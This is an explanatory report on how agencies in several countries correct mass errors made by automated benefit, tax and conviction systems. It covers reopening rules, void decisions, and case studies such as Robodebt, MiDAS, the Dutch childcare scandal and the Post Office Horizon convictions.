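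In Britain, the outcome depends on which benefit the claimant receives. For older benefits and some newer ones, such as Personal Independence Payment, the department can recover an overpayment only if the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose a material fact. For Universal Credit, it can recover any overpayment, including one caused entirely by its own mistake, although it can choose to waive the debt. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), the High Court held that a refusal to waive such a debt was unlawful, partly because officials had assured the claimant she was entitled to the money.

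Under France's general rule, the agency would be about 32 months too late. But if the law on her benefit let it recover two years of overpayments, she would have to repay 2,400. In Australia, the overpayment would be a debt, but the agency would normally have to waive it if it arose solely from the agency's own administrative error and she received the money in good faith.

People disagree about how far such protection should go. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's instructions list public interests that count against it: agencies should obey the law, treat like cases alike and spend public money only for purposes the law allows. A neighbour with the same work record who received the correct 1,000 might reasonably resent the difference. But the agency chose the program and could have tested it, whereas the claimant probably could not check the calculation. If she had to repay any overpayment caused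 by a program's error, she could never safely spend her benefit.

### When a later ruling reveals the error

The errors discussed so far are mistakes of fact. A program can also apply a rule exactly as its designers intended and still produce a wrong decision because the agency misunderstood the law. Claimants usually receive less back pay for a mistake of law than for a mistake of fact.

In Britain, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 limits how far back other claimants can benefit from a test case. Suppose the department's program leaves out a supplement of 100 a month because officials misread the regulations. On 1 September 2025 a tribunal rules in one claimant's favour that the supplement was payable. For any period before that date, the department must still decide other people's claims as if its old reading had been correct. At the start of March 2026, a woman who had gone without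 the supplement since March 2023 would therefore receive six months of arrears, or 600, instead of 3,600 for the full three years. The definition of official error also excludes errors of law that only a later ruling exposed.

Germany has a similar rule for benefits from the employment agency. If the Federal Social Court's settled case law rejects the agency's interpretation, the agency corrects final decisions only from the date that case law became settled. If the Constitutional Court strikes down a provision, corrections start after its ruling. The agency fully corrects decisions still open to challenge. In the United States, the Social Security Administration's *Time Limit for Reopening Final Determinations and Decisions* states that a changed legal interpretation is not in itself good cause, so the woman could not reopen her three-year-old decision on that ground.

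These limits make the cost of a new ruling more predictable and avoid disturbing decisions that everyone had treated as settled. But the claimant who brought the test case may get all her arrears while people in an identical position get only part of theirs. An agency also pays less the later a successful challenge comes. Well-advised claimants have a reason to appeal early just to keep their cases open, which adds to the tribunals' work.

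An agency may have a financial reason to blame a software fault on a misunderstanding of the law instead of a programming error. The specification can show which it was. If the specification required the supplement and the programmers forgot to include it, the error was in the program, but if the specification excluded the supplement, the agency had misread the law. An agency should therefore keep the specification with each version of the software.

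Agencies sometimes relax the limit on how far back they will correct a decision. When Britain's Department for Work and Pensions moved people from older incapacity benefits to Employment and Support Allowance, it failed to check whether some qualified for an additional income-related payment. The department at first planned to pay arrears only from 21 October 2014, the date of a tribunal ruling on the issue. In July 2018, facing a legal challenge, it agreed to pay from the date each person had moved to the new benefit.

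European Union law can sometimes require an agency to reopen a decision because of a later ruling. The Dutch company Kühne & Heitz exported poultry and received export refunds, which the authorities later demanded back because they thought the company had classified the meat wrongly. It challenged the demand and lost in the highest Dutch court for such cases. A later judgment of the EU's Court of Justice showed that the company had probably been right. In *Kühne & Heitz* (2004), the Court held that an agency must re-examine a final decision if four conditions are met:

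1. National law gives the agency the power to reopen it.
2. The decision became final because a national court of last instance upheld it.
3. That court misinterpreted EU law, as a later judgment of the Court of Justice shows, and had not asked the Court of Justice for a ruling.
4. The person complained to the agency immediately after learning of the later judgment.

The Court relaxed the last condition in *Kempter* (2008), holding that EU law sets no time limit but that countries may set reasonable ones. The second condition, that a court of last instance upheld the decision, is the main obstacle for most people. The woman with the disability benefit never appealed, so *Kühne & Heitz* would not help her. The judgment favours people who appealed as far as they could, which few people on a small income will do.

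### Void decisions

The law treats a void decision as if it had never been made, so it cannot become final. If every faulty automated decision were void, the woman with the underpaid benefit would not have to worry about missed deadlines.

German law treats few administrative decisions as void. Under Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 44 Nichtigkeit des Verwaltungsakts*, a decision is void if it has an especially serious defect that is obvious to anyone who considers the circumstances sensibly. The law also lists specific cases, such as a written decision that does not show which agency issued it. A letter awarding 900 instead of 1,000 would not be void, because nobody could spot the error by reading it. Many automated errors are serious for the person affected but not obvious.

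France uses nullity for a different purpose, to encourage openness about algorithms. An agency that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm must tell the person so. Since July 2020, claimants have been able to have a decision annulled if it lacks this notice, according to the French answer in *Case 1*, a collection of national legal reports (Zußner and Wang, 2026). The rule has little to do with accuracy, because a correct refusal can be annulled for lacking the notice, and an agency can satisfy the rule by including the notice even if its calculation is wrong. Claimants raise the missing notice in an appeal, so the rule probably does not help someone who has missed the deadline to appeal.

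Treating every faulty decision as void would also remove the protection that finality gives to people who benefited. Suppose a program decides 100,000 claims, underpays 1,500 people and overpays 500. If the 2,000 wrong decisions are void, the underpaid can claim their arrears without a time limit, but the overpaid lose the decisions they relied on.

If the fault voids every decision from that model version, another 98,000 people lose the legal basis for payments that were correct. Deciding their claims again would take staff 49,000 hours, at half an hour per case. The agency would also have to decide what to pay them in the meantime.

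An agency could use the same argument to avoid keeping its own promises. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter offering to settle his tax debt for a lump sum of about $839,000, which seemed to include the interest. He paid it. The office later demanded more interest, explaining that an official had entered figures into a template and had not checked the letter the computer produced.

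In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three federal judges held that the letter was not a decision to cancel the remaining interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to cancel it. The dissenting judge objected that this view did not fit the way agencies now use computers. If it applied generally, an agency could disown a favourable automated letter whenever it proved expensive. Australian social security law avoids this problem by treating a decision made by an authorised computer program as the decision of the official in charge.

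Sometimes it is unclear whether a program has made a decision. *Case 1* concerns an imaginary restaurant owner who applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. The website shows a message that she is not eligible and blocks the application without giving a reason. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, reports that the example came from real events in the Netherlands and that the first legal question is whether the message counts as a decision.

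The German lawyers in *Case 1* thought it open to dispute whether the message was a decision, because it might only inform the applicant without settling her rights. If so, it cannot become final, but she also has no decision to appeal. An agency can avoid the problem by sending a proper decision letter with reasons and a deadline.

A duty to reopen decisions in favour of the person affected would achieve most of what voidness is meant to achieve. The German duty and the British rule on official error both leave a decision in force until the agency corrects it, so other people can keep relying on the decisions they received. Voidness suits extreme cases better, such as when a program issues decisions that no law allows the agency to make.

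### How national lawyers would handle a wrong AI tax bill

Another set of reports from the same project considers what happens when the person does challenge the decision in time. In *Case 5* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), lawyers consider an imaginary taxpayer, Mrs Lupin, in eleven legal systems. A data-mining program that looks for fraud produces a demand for extra tax for 2022 and a penalty. Her income and tax were the same in 2021, when nobody objected, and the tax office's only explanation for the demand is that the program produced it.

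Most of the lawyers expected her to win, though for different reasons. De Bellis, who compares their answers in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, writes that courts in Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK would probably annul the demand because the office gave no proper reasons. In Germany, Estonia and France, the main problem with the demand would be a lack of evidence. The German lawyers added that the program's suspicion would have no value as evidence in a criminal case. The American lawyers were less optimistic and thought a court was unlikely to decide the tax question afresh.

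Mrs Lupin could not rely on the AI Act's right to an explanation, because the Act does not classify systems that detect financial fraud as high-risk. She would have to use each country's ordinary rules on reasons and evidence. Those rules suit her case well because the tax office has no explanation. They would help less if the office used a language model to write a clear and plausible explanation for a wrong bill. A court would then have to check the figures themselves.

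The systems also differ in who makes the new decision. In Germany, France and Austria, the court can set the correct amount itself. The Austrian court must establish the facts and may not accept the program's result without examining it. Dutch and UK courts normally send the case back to the tax office, though a Dutch court can set a deadline and give instructions. If the office runs the same model version again, it may produce the same wrong bill, so a court that sends a case back should require the office to use a repaired version or have a human official decide.

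In France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, Mrs Lupin would have to ask the tax office to reconsider before going to court. Dutch scholars value this stage because a cluster of objections can reveal a fault in the program early. De Bellis reports that in Austria only the court could review the decision.

The German answer is the most relevant to errors discovered late. Suppose the dispute over 2022 reveals that the program had also overcharged Mrs Lupin in earlier years. The German lawyers thought that she would probably be too late to challenge those bills and that the tax office could no longer revoke them. The tax code separately allows corrections of obvious slips, such as arithmetical mistakes, until the limitation period for the tax has run out, but a subtler fault in the program might not qualify. A German who received too little unemployment benefit because of a similar fault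 would be entitled to a correction under section 44 of SGB X, even if she too had missed the deadline.

The American answer describes a dispute over a New York county's use of an algorithm to reassess home values for property tax. Some owners whose homes had fallen in value did not get a lower tax bill, and they sued, arguing that the reassessment was rushed and arbitrary. In *Berliner v. Nassau County* (2020), a state court let almost all of their claims proceed and allowed them to sue as a class instead of separately.

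## Correcting thousands of decisions at once

An agency with the legal power to reopen one wrong decision may not have the staff to reopen all of them. If a faulty program has made 400,000 decisions and each takes two hours to review, the work takes 800,000 hours, or one year for 500 reviewers working 1,600 hours each. If each case takes 20 hours because staff must find old payslips and write to former employers, the same team needs ten years. Each correction also becomes more expensive while people wait.

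### Design choices

A blanket correction avoids most of this work, but it also changes decisions that were right. Suppose each correction costs the agency £500 and a reviewer costs £40 an hour. A two-hour review costs £80, so correcting everybody is cheaper than reviewing each case only if fewer than 16% of the decisions were right. A 20-hour review costs £800, more than the correction, so correcting everybody is cheaper even if most decisions were right. This calculation leaves out non-financial harm, which could far outweigh £500 if a dangerous driver's licence were restored by mistake.

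The agency can also correct every decision in the class except those it justifies before a deadline. This puts the work on the agency that made the errors, and the agency will usually try to justify only the decisions for which it has strong evidence.

An agency also has to choose between waiting for applications and correcting cases unprompted. Applicants supply their own addresses and bank details, which saves staff a lot of searching. But many people who lost money will never hear of the scheme, or will not trust the agency that wronged them. An agency that acts unprompted reaches more of these people if its records are up to date.

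The agency must also decide whether to keep collecting disputed debts in the meantime. A pause stops the losses from growing, but the debt stays on the person's record. Finally, the agency can refund only what it took, or it can also compensate people for consequences such as eviction. Refunds require only the payment records, but compensation normally requires evidence from each person, which brings back the shortage of reviewers unless the agency pays fixed sums.

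### Eight programmes compared

| Programme | First warning | Stopped | Correction | Scale | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2014, internal legal advice | 2019 | Refunds from 2020, compensation from late 2026 | 526,000 people | Blanket refunds, then compensation for people who registered | About A$2.4 billion |
| MiDAS fraud findings, Michigan | 2015, lawsuit | 2015 | Review finished in 2017, settlement approved in 2024 | About 44,000 findings reversed | Review of every case, then a class action | US$20 million settlement, plus refunds |
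| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2017, ombudsman's report | 2019 | From 2020 | Over 40,000 parents | Applications, fixed payment, then individual assessment | Billions of euros |
| Medicaid renewals, United States | Summer 2023 | September 2023 | From September 2023 | Nearly 500,000 people | Blanket reinstatement | Cost of the restored cover |
| Child benefit, United Kingdom | Autumn 2025 | October 2025 | From October 2025 | About 23,500 families | Review of every case | Back payments |
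| Drug laboratory convictions, Massachusetts | 2011 | 2012 | April 2017 | Over 21,000 cases | Court-ordered dismissal, with exceptions | Refunds of fines and fees |
| Post Office convictions, United Kingdom | By 2009, press reports | By 2015 | Act of May 2024 | Hundreds of convictions | Exoneration by statute | Over £1 billion for all Post Office redress |
| Income apportionment, Australia | 2020, Senate committee | 2021 | From January 2026 | Up to 3 million people | Law validating the method, with payments on application | Up to A$600 per debt |

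Only the Dutch programme involved a learned model, which picked out applications for officials to check. The other computer systems followed rules that people had written, and the Massachusetts errors came from a chemist. So none of these programmes shows how an agency would correct hundreds of thousands of decisions that a learned model made by itself. A fixed rule is easier to trace because staff can read it and search for the cases it covers.

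### Robodebt

Australia reduces a person's benefits for each fortnight in which they earn money. The Robodebt system compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with the yearly earnings in their tax records. If the two differed and the person did not supply other evidence, the system divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Her income averages A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so the system would assume she earned that much in each fortnight she was on benefits, when she actually earned nothing. It would then demand her benefits back, and she would have to find old payslips to prove it wrong.

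Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that the Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. He describes it as little more than an older data-matching process without the human checks. Staff had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, while the automated scheme raised 20,000 a week.

Appeals did almost nothing to stop the scheme. Carney calculates that only one debt in 2,000, about 400 in all, reached an outside tribunal. When the government lost there, it did not appeal, which kept the rulings from becoming public. The scheme ended only after a claimant took the government to the Federal Court, which declared her debt unlawful in November 2019.

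The government could then refund people without reviewing each case, because averaged income was not valid evidence of a debt. Some people had probably been overpaid, but the government would have needed proper evidence to recover the money. Repayments and cancelled debts totalled A$1.751 billion.

Compensation took much longer. In the first class action, the government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest on the money it had taken, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The court approved the settlement in June 2021. SBS reports that a public inquiry, the Royal Commission, later uncovered information that had not been considered in the settlement. The claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed in 2024, and the government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*,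 Attorney-General Rowland presented the new money as compensation for harm.

The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million for claimants, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme. About 125,000 people registered, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. Administration could cost up to A$480 per claimant.

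People who did not register get nothing. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a registration deadline of 6 March 2026, and late registration closed on 15 May. Fewer than a quarter of the 526,000 people with debts registered, although some of the others were not eligible. The government had sent notices by post, email, text message and its online service, so take-up can be poor even when an agency has people's contact details.

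Claimants can choose a faster fixed payment or a more precise individual assessment. Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but doesn't expect to start making payments for individual assessments until mid-2028.

Australia has since tried to make individual appeals lead to wider corrections. The head of its new review tribunal can refer a systemic problem to the department responsible, which has three months to report what it has done. This could expose a fault sooner, but Carney notes that nothing guarantees the department will fix it.

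### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to look for fraud. The program compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire if they differed. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. If nobody replied in time, the program could find the claimant guilty of fraud without human involvement. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from wages and tax refunds.

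The state stopped these fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings one by one. It reversed about 85% of the 40,195 that the program had made alone, and about 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had some part.

Michigan's caseload was manageable, since 62,784 reviews at two hours each would take about 80 people one year. Reviewers also separated dishonest claimants from people who had made a mistake, which a blanket correction could not have done.

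By August 2017 the agency had refunded about US$21 million. Refunds did not make up for bankruptcies or lost homes, so claimants sued for damages. The state argued that they had sued too late and that the law did not allow such claims. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022. The state then agreed to pay US$20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

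### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority demanded tens of thousands of euros from parents over small errors in their claims for childcare benefits. A missing signature or an unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit. From 2013 the authority also used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for risk. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the data protection regulator later found that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

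The model mainly affected whom officials investigated. The size of the demands came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the courts accepted until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019. Withdrawing only the model would have left parents with the same debts.

In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to each parent harmed by the scandal, even if they had lost less. Parents had to apply, and officials made a quick first check. Those with larger losses could ask for a full assessment. The government also paused the collection of many of the parents' debts so that creditors could not take the compensation.

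The fixed payment was meant to bring quick relief, but it was large enough to attract many applicants who did not qualify. Nearly 70,000 parents registered by the end of 2023, and the government accepted just over 40,000 as victims. Staff had to check the other applications too, while families with the greatest losses waited for full assessments. In 2025 the government was still working through those assessments and expected to continue until at least 2027.

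A smaller payment for everyone who passed the quick check might have attracted fewer weak claims and left more staff for serious ones. But it would have given less immediate help to parents who had lost their homes.

### Two quick corrections

American states suspended most checks on who qualified for Medicaid, the health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, during the pandemic and resumed them in April 2023. States must try to renew a person's cover from data they already hold before asking for a form. Software in many states wrongly checked whole households instead of individuals. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so a child who clearly qualified could lose cover because a parent had not returned a form.

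The federal government wrote to the states about the fault on 30 August 2023. States had to stop removing people in this way and restore cover to those they had removed. They could check each person's eligibility properly afterwards. Within about three weeks of the letter, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had reported the fault, and nearly 500,000 people were due to regain their cover.

This worked quickly because the states had removed these people only months earlier and still had their records. The remedy was easy to reverse, because a state could later end the cover of someone who no longer qualified. Restored cover could pay some medical bills from the gap, but it could not give a child the treatment she had missed. Starting at the end of 2026, a 2025 law will require states to check many adults' eligibility every six months instead of every year, so a similar fault could affect them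 twice as often.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families in 2025 because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. The records often showed a parent leaving the country but not coming back, for example when a family in Northern Ireland flew out of Belfast and returned through Dublin. HMRC asked parents to prove that they still lived in the UK, although its own tax records showed that many of them worked there.

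After press reports in October 2025, HMRC apologised and began reviewing every case. Its later figures suggested that more than half of the families were still entitled to the benefit. HMRC also changed the procedure so that staff check tax records first and parents have a month to reply before payments stop.

That change in order matters more than the quality of the travel data. A missing record now usually leads only to a letter, whereas under the old procedure it stopped a family's income until the parents proved where they lived.

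### Bridgeman and the Massachusetts drug cases

Courts can make blanket corrections too. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston, tampered with evidence and reported results for samples she had not tested. Prosecutors had used her work in more than 20,000 cases. If reopening each case took a lawyer 20 hours, 50 lawyers each working 1,600 hours a year would need five years to reopen 20,000 cases.

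In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), civil liberties lawyers asked the state's highest court to dismiss all the cases at once. The majority thought this went too far, because prosecutors might still be able to prove some cases without Dookhan's work. It gave prosecutors 90 days to drop the cases they could not or did not want to prosecute again, which the court would then dismiss permanently. Defendants in the remaining cases would get a notice and a lawyer. If there were not enough lawyers, the court could dismiss more cases.

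In April 2017 the court dismissed more than 21,000 cases, and prosecutors kept only a few hundred. This was close to what the civil liberties lawyers had wanted. Under the earlier approach, each defendant had to learn about the scandal and then ask a court for help. The new procedure shifted the work to prosecutors, who decided that very few cases were worth the effort.

Many of the defendants had probably possessed drugs, and some had admitted it. Most had already served their sentences, so the dismissals released few people from prison. They mainly removed criminal records that could stop someone from getting a job or lead to deportation. To recover fines and fees, defendants had to bring a separate class action, which the state settled in 2022 for up to US$14 million.

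### Exoneration by statute

The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because an accounting program called Horizon showed money missing. The program had faults that could create false shortfalls. In the just over three years to January 2024, the courts overturned fewer than 100 of more than 900 convictions. At about 30 a year, overturning the rest would have taken more than 25 years, and some of those convicted were already old or had died. Many had not appealed because they no longer trusted the courts.

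Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024. Nobody had to apply. A conviction qualified if it met a list of conditions:

- The Post Office or certain public prosecutors had brought the case.
- The offence was one of a listed group, such as theft, fraud or false accounting.
- It allegedly took place between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018.
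- The person worked in a post office that was using Horizon, and the alleged offence was connected with that work.

Officials could check these conditions from records without deciding whether Horizon had caused a particular shortfall. The Scottish Parliament passed a similar Act a few weeks later.

The government accepted that the Act would clear some guilty people, but thought this was better than leaving hundreds of innocent people convicted. It partly addressed the problem by requiring people to sign a statement that they did not commit the offence before they can claim compensation, either as a fixed £600,000 or through an individual assessment. Anyone who lies in the statement can be prosecuted for fraud.

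The other main objection was that Parliament had overruled the courts. Judges are supposed to decide individual cases without political pressure, and a parliament that can cancel convictions it finds embarrassing might do so for its friends. The government replied that the Post Office's conduct had made the case exceptional and that the Act should not set a precedent. The Act also excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld.

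That exception respected the judges, but it had the odd result that someone who appealed early and lost remained convicted, while a colleague convicted on similar evidence who had never appealed was cleared. The person who lost has to seek another appeal through the Criminal Cases Review Commission.

The Act was written for Horizon cases, so it also does not cover Capture, a similar accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. People harmed by Capture have to seek redress separately. In October 2025 the commission sent the first Capture conviction to the Court of Appeal.

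### Australia's validation of income apportionment

A legislature can also make past errors lawful. Before December 2020, Australian law required officials to count wages in the benefit fortnight in which a person first earned, derived or received them. Payslips often covered a different period and did not show which days the person had worked. Officials therefore spread the pay evenly over the days the payslip covered, a practice called income apportionment.

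Suppose a benefit fortnight began on a Thursday and a shop paid a woman A$700 for the week from Monday to Sunday. Officials would count A$100 a day, putting A$300 in the old fortnight and A$400 in the new one. If she had worked only at the weekend, all A$700 belonged in the new fortnight. This method could therefore produce the wrong debt, though it was much less crude than Robodebt, which could spread a year's pay over months when someone earned nothing.

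A Senate committee raised concerns in October 2020. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, stopped raising the debts in mid-2021 but did not begin to pause recovery of existing ones until October 2023. In 2023 the government conceded that the practice had been unlawful from at least 2003 to 2020, according to *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026).

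The pause covered about 148,000 debts worth A$1.1 billion. People no longer had to make payments, but some had trouble getting a loan or a job because the debt was still on their record. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that if each paused case lowered someone's quality of life by 0.5%, the harm would be worth A$196 million a year. The 0.5% is an assumption, but the calculation shows how small harms to each person could add up during a long pause.

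The department counted 5.5 million debts that apportionment might have affected, worth A$4.4 billion and owed by about 3 million people. The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had already repaid 97% of them. An earlier estimate in the Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* was slightly lower. Rudge and O'Donovan cite up to 1.7 million people and A$2.9 billion for 2003 to 2020 alone.

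To find out how much difference the practice made, officials examined 970 debts. Apportionment had affected 614 of them, and there was enough information to recalculate 409:

| Result of recalculation | Debts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, but money still owed | 243 | 59% |
| Reduced to nothing, or the government owed money | 29 | 7% |
| Higher | 126 | 31% |
| No change | 11 | 3% |

The median change was less than A$100, but officials could not recalculate a third of the affected debts, which might have changed by more. They had not asked employers or banks for the missing records.

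Recalculating a simple debt takes 7.5 hours, and a complex one takes 30. Even at Australia's minimum wage, correcting a simple debt by A$100 would cost well over A$100 in labour. If 63% of the 5.5 million debts needed recalculation, 500 reviewers would take more than 30 years even if every case were simple. The department also expected the work to require about 2.6 million requests to employers and banks, some of which no longer exist.

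Among welfare groups, Economic Justice Australia asked the government to waive current debts instead, and the Australian Council of Social Service wanted it to waive all affected debts. The department objected that a full waiver would return about A$4 billion, although more than 90% of the people in its sample would still have owed something. This is a strong argument against refunding everything, but a weaker one against refunding part of each debt or waiving only outstanding debts, which had also left people uncertain for years.

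The government chose to validate the old calculations and offer limited payments. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, which became law on 4 December 2025, treats past decisions as if apportionment had never made them invalid, but expressly excludes Robodebt. It also lets officials making new decisions apportion income from before December 2020 if they know the pay period but not the benefit fortnight in which the person earned the money.

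People with an affected debt can apply for a payment. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* gives the amounts:

| Original debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Under A$200 | The full amount of the debt |
| A$200 to A$1,999 | A$200 |
| A$2,000 to A$4,999 | A$400 |
| A$5,000 or more | A$600 |

The scheme covers debts for periods between 20 September 2003 and 6 December 2020. Applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027, with up to another year in special circumstances, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme*. The payment does not cancel the debt, and CSMC (2026), an Australian charity for single mothers, warns that Services Australia may ask people to resume repaying it.

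Most people whose debts were slightly wrong will receive more than the amount of the error. Matthew Chaplin, a student with a supermarket job, had a debt of A$911.98, which fell to A$806.16 when recalculated without apportionment. Someone with the same figures would get A$200 for an error of about A$106. People whose debts were too low can also claim. But a person who repaid A$6,000 and should have owed nothing would get only A$600.

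She could turn down the payment and sue. The Act preserves some existing claims under judge-made law, which might include a claim to recover money the government had no right to take. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up all claims based on apportionment. The people with the largest errors therefore have the strongest reason to get legal advice before accepting, but they may not know how large their error was, because the scheme avoids recalculating it.

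Take-up will be limited too. The department's best estimate was that 900,000 people would apply, covering about 1.6 million debts, and that staff would reject about 595,000 of those because apportionment had not affected them. It allowed until June 2029 to process the applications. Even a scheme that avoids recalculating debts can take years if staff must check whether each person belongs to the class.

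On 6 November 2025, four weeks before the Act passed, the High Court agreed to hear Chaplin's appeal. He argued that if officials could not tell in which fortnight he had earned his wages, they could not count them at all. A dissenting judge in the lower court had largely agreed, holding that officials should not demand money unless satisfied that they had overpaid that amount.

On 17 June 2026 the High Court of Australia unanimously rejected the appeal in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026). It held that officials who could not tell when someone had earned money had to count it in the fortnight when they were satisfied that the person had received it. The ruling helped the government, but the court did not approve apportionment, which spreads the money over more than one fortnight. Lye, the head of the department, then directed people with affected debts to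 the payment scheme.

The Australian and British Acts each replaced thousands of individual decisions with one rule. The British Act favoured the people affected by overturning their convictions, while the Australian Act favoured the government by protecting money it had collected unlawfully. A legislature that validates its own government's errors has a financial interest in the result, so it has more reason to publish the sampling evidence and to preserve a way for people with unusually large losses to seek redress.

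In August 2025 the Australian government also announced that it would raise the limit for waiving small, accidental debts to A$250. In *Delivering a fairer, more efficient social security system*, the Department of Social Services said it expected this to cancel or prevent about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26, many of which would have cost more to collect than they were worth.
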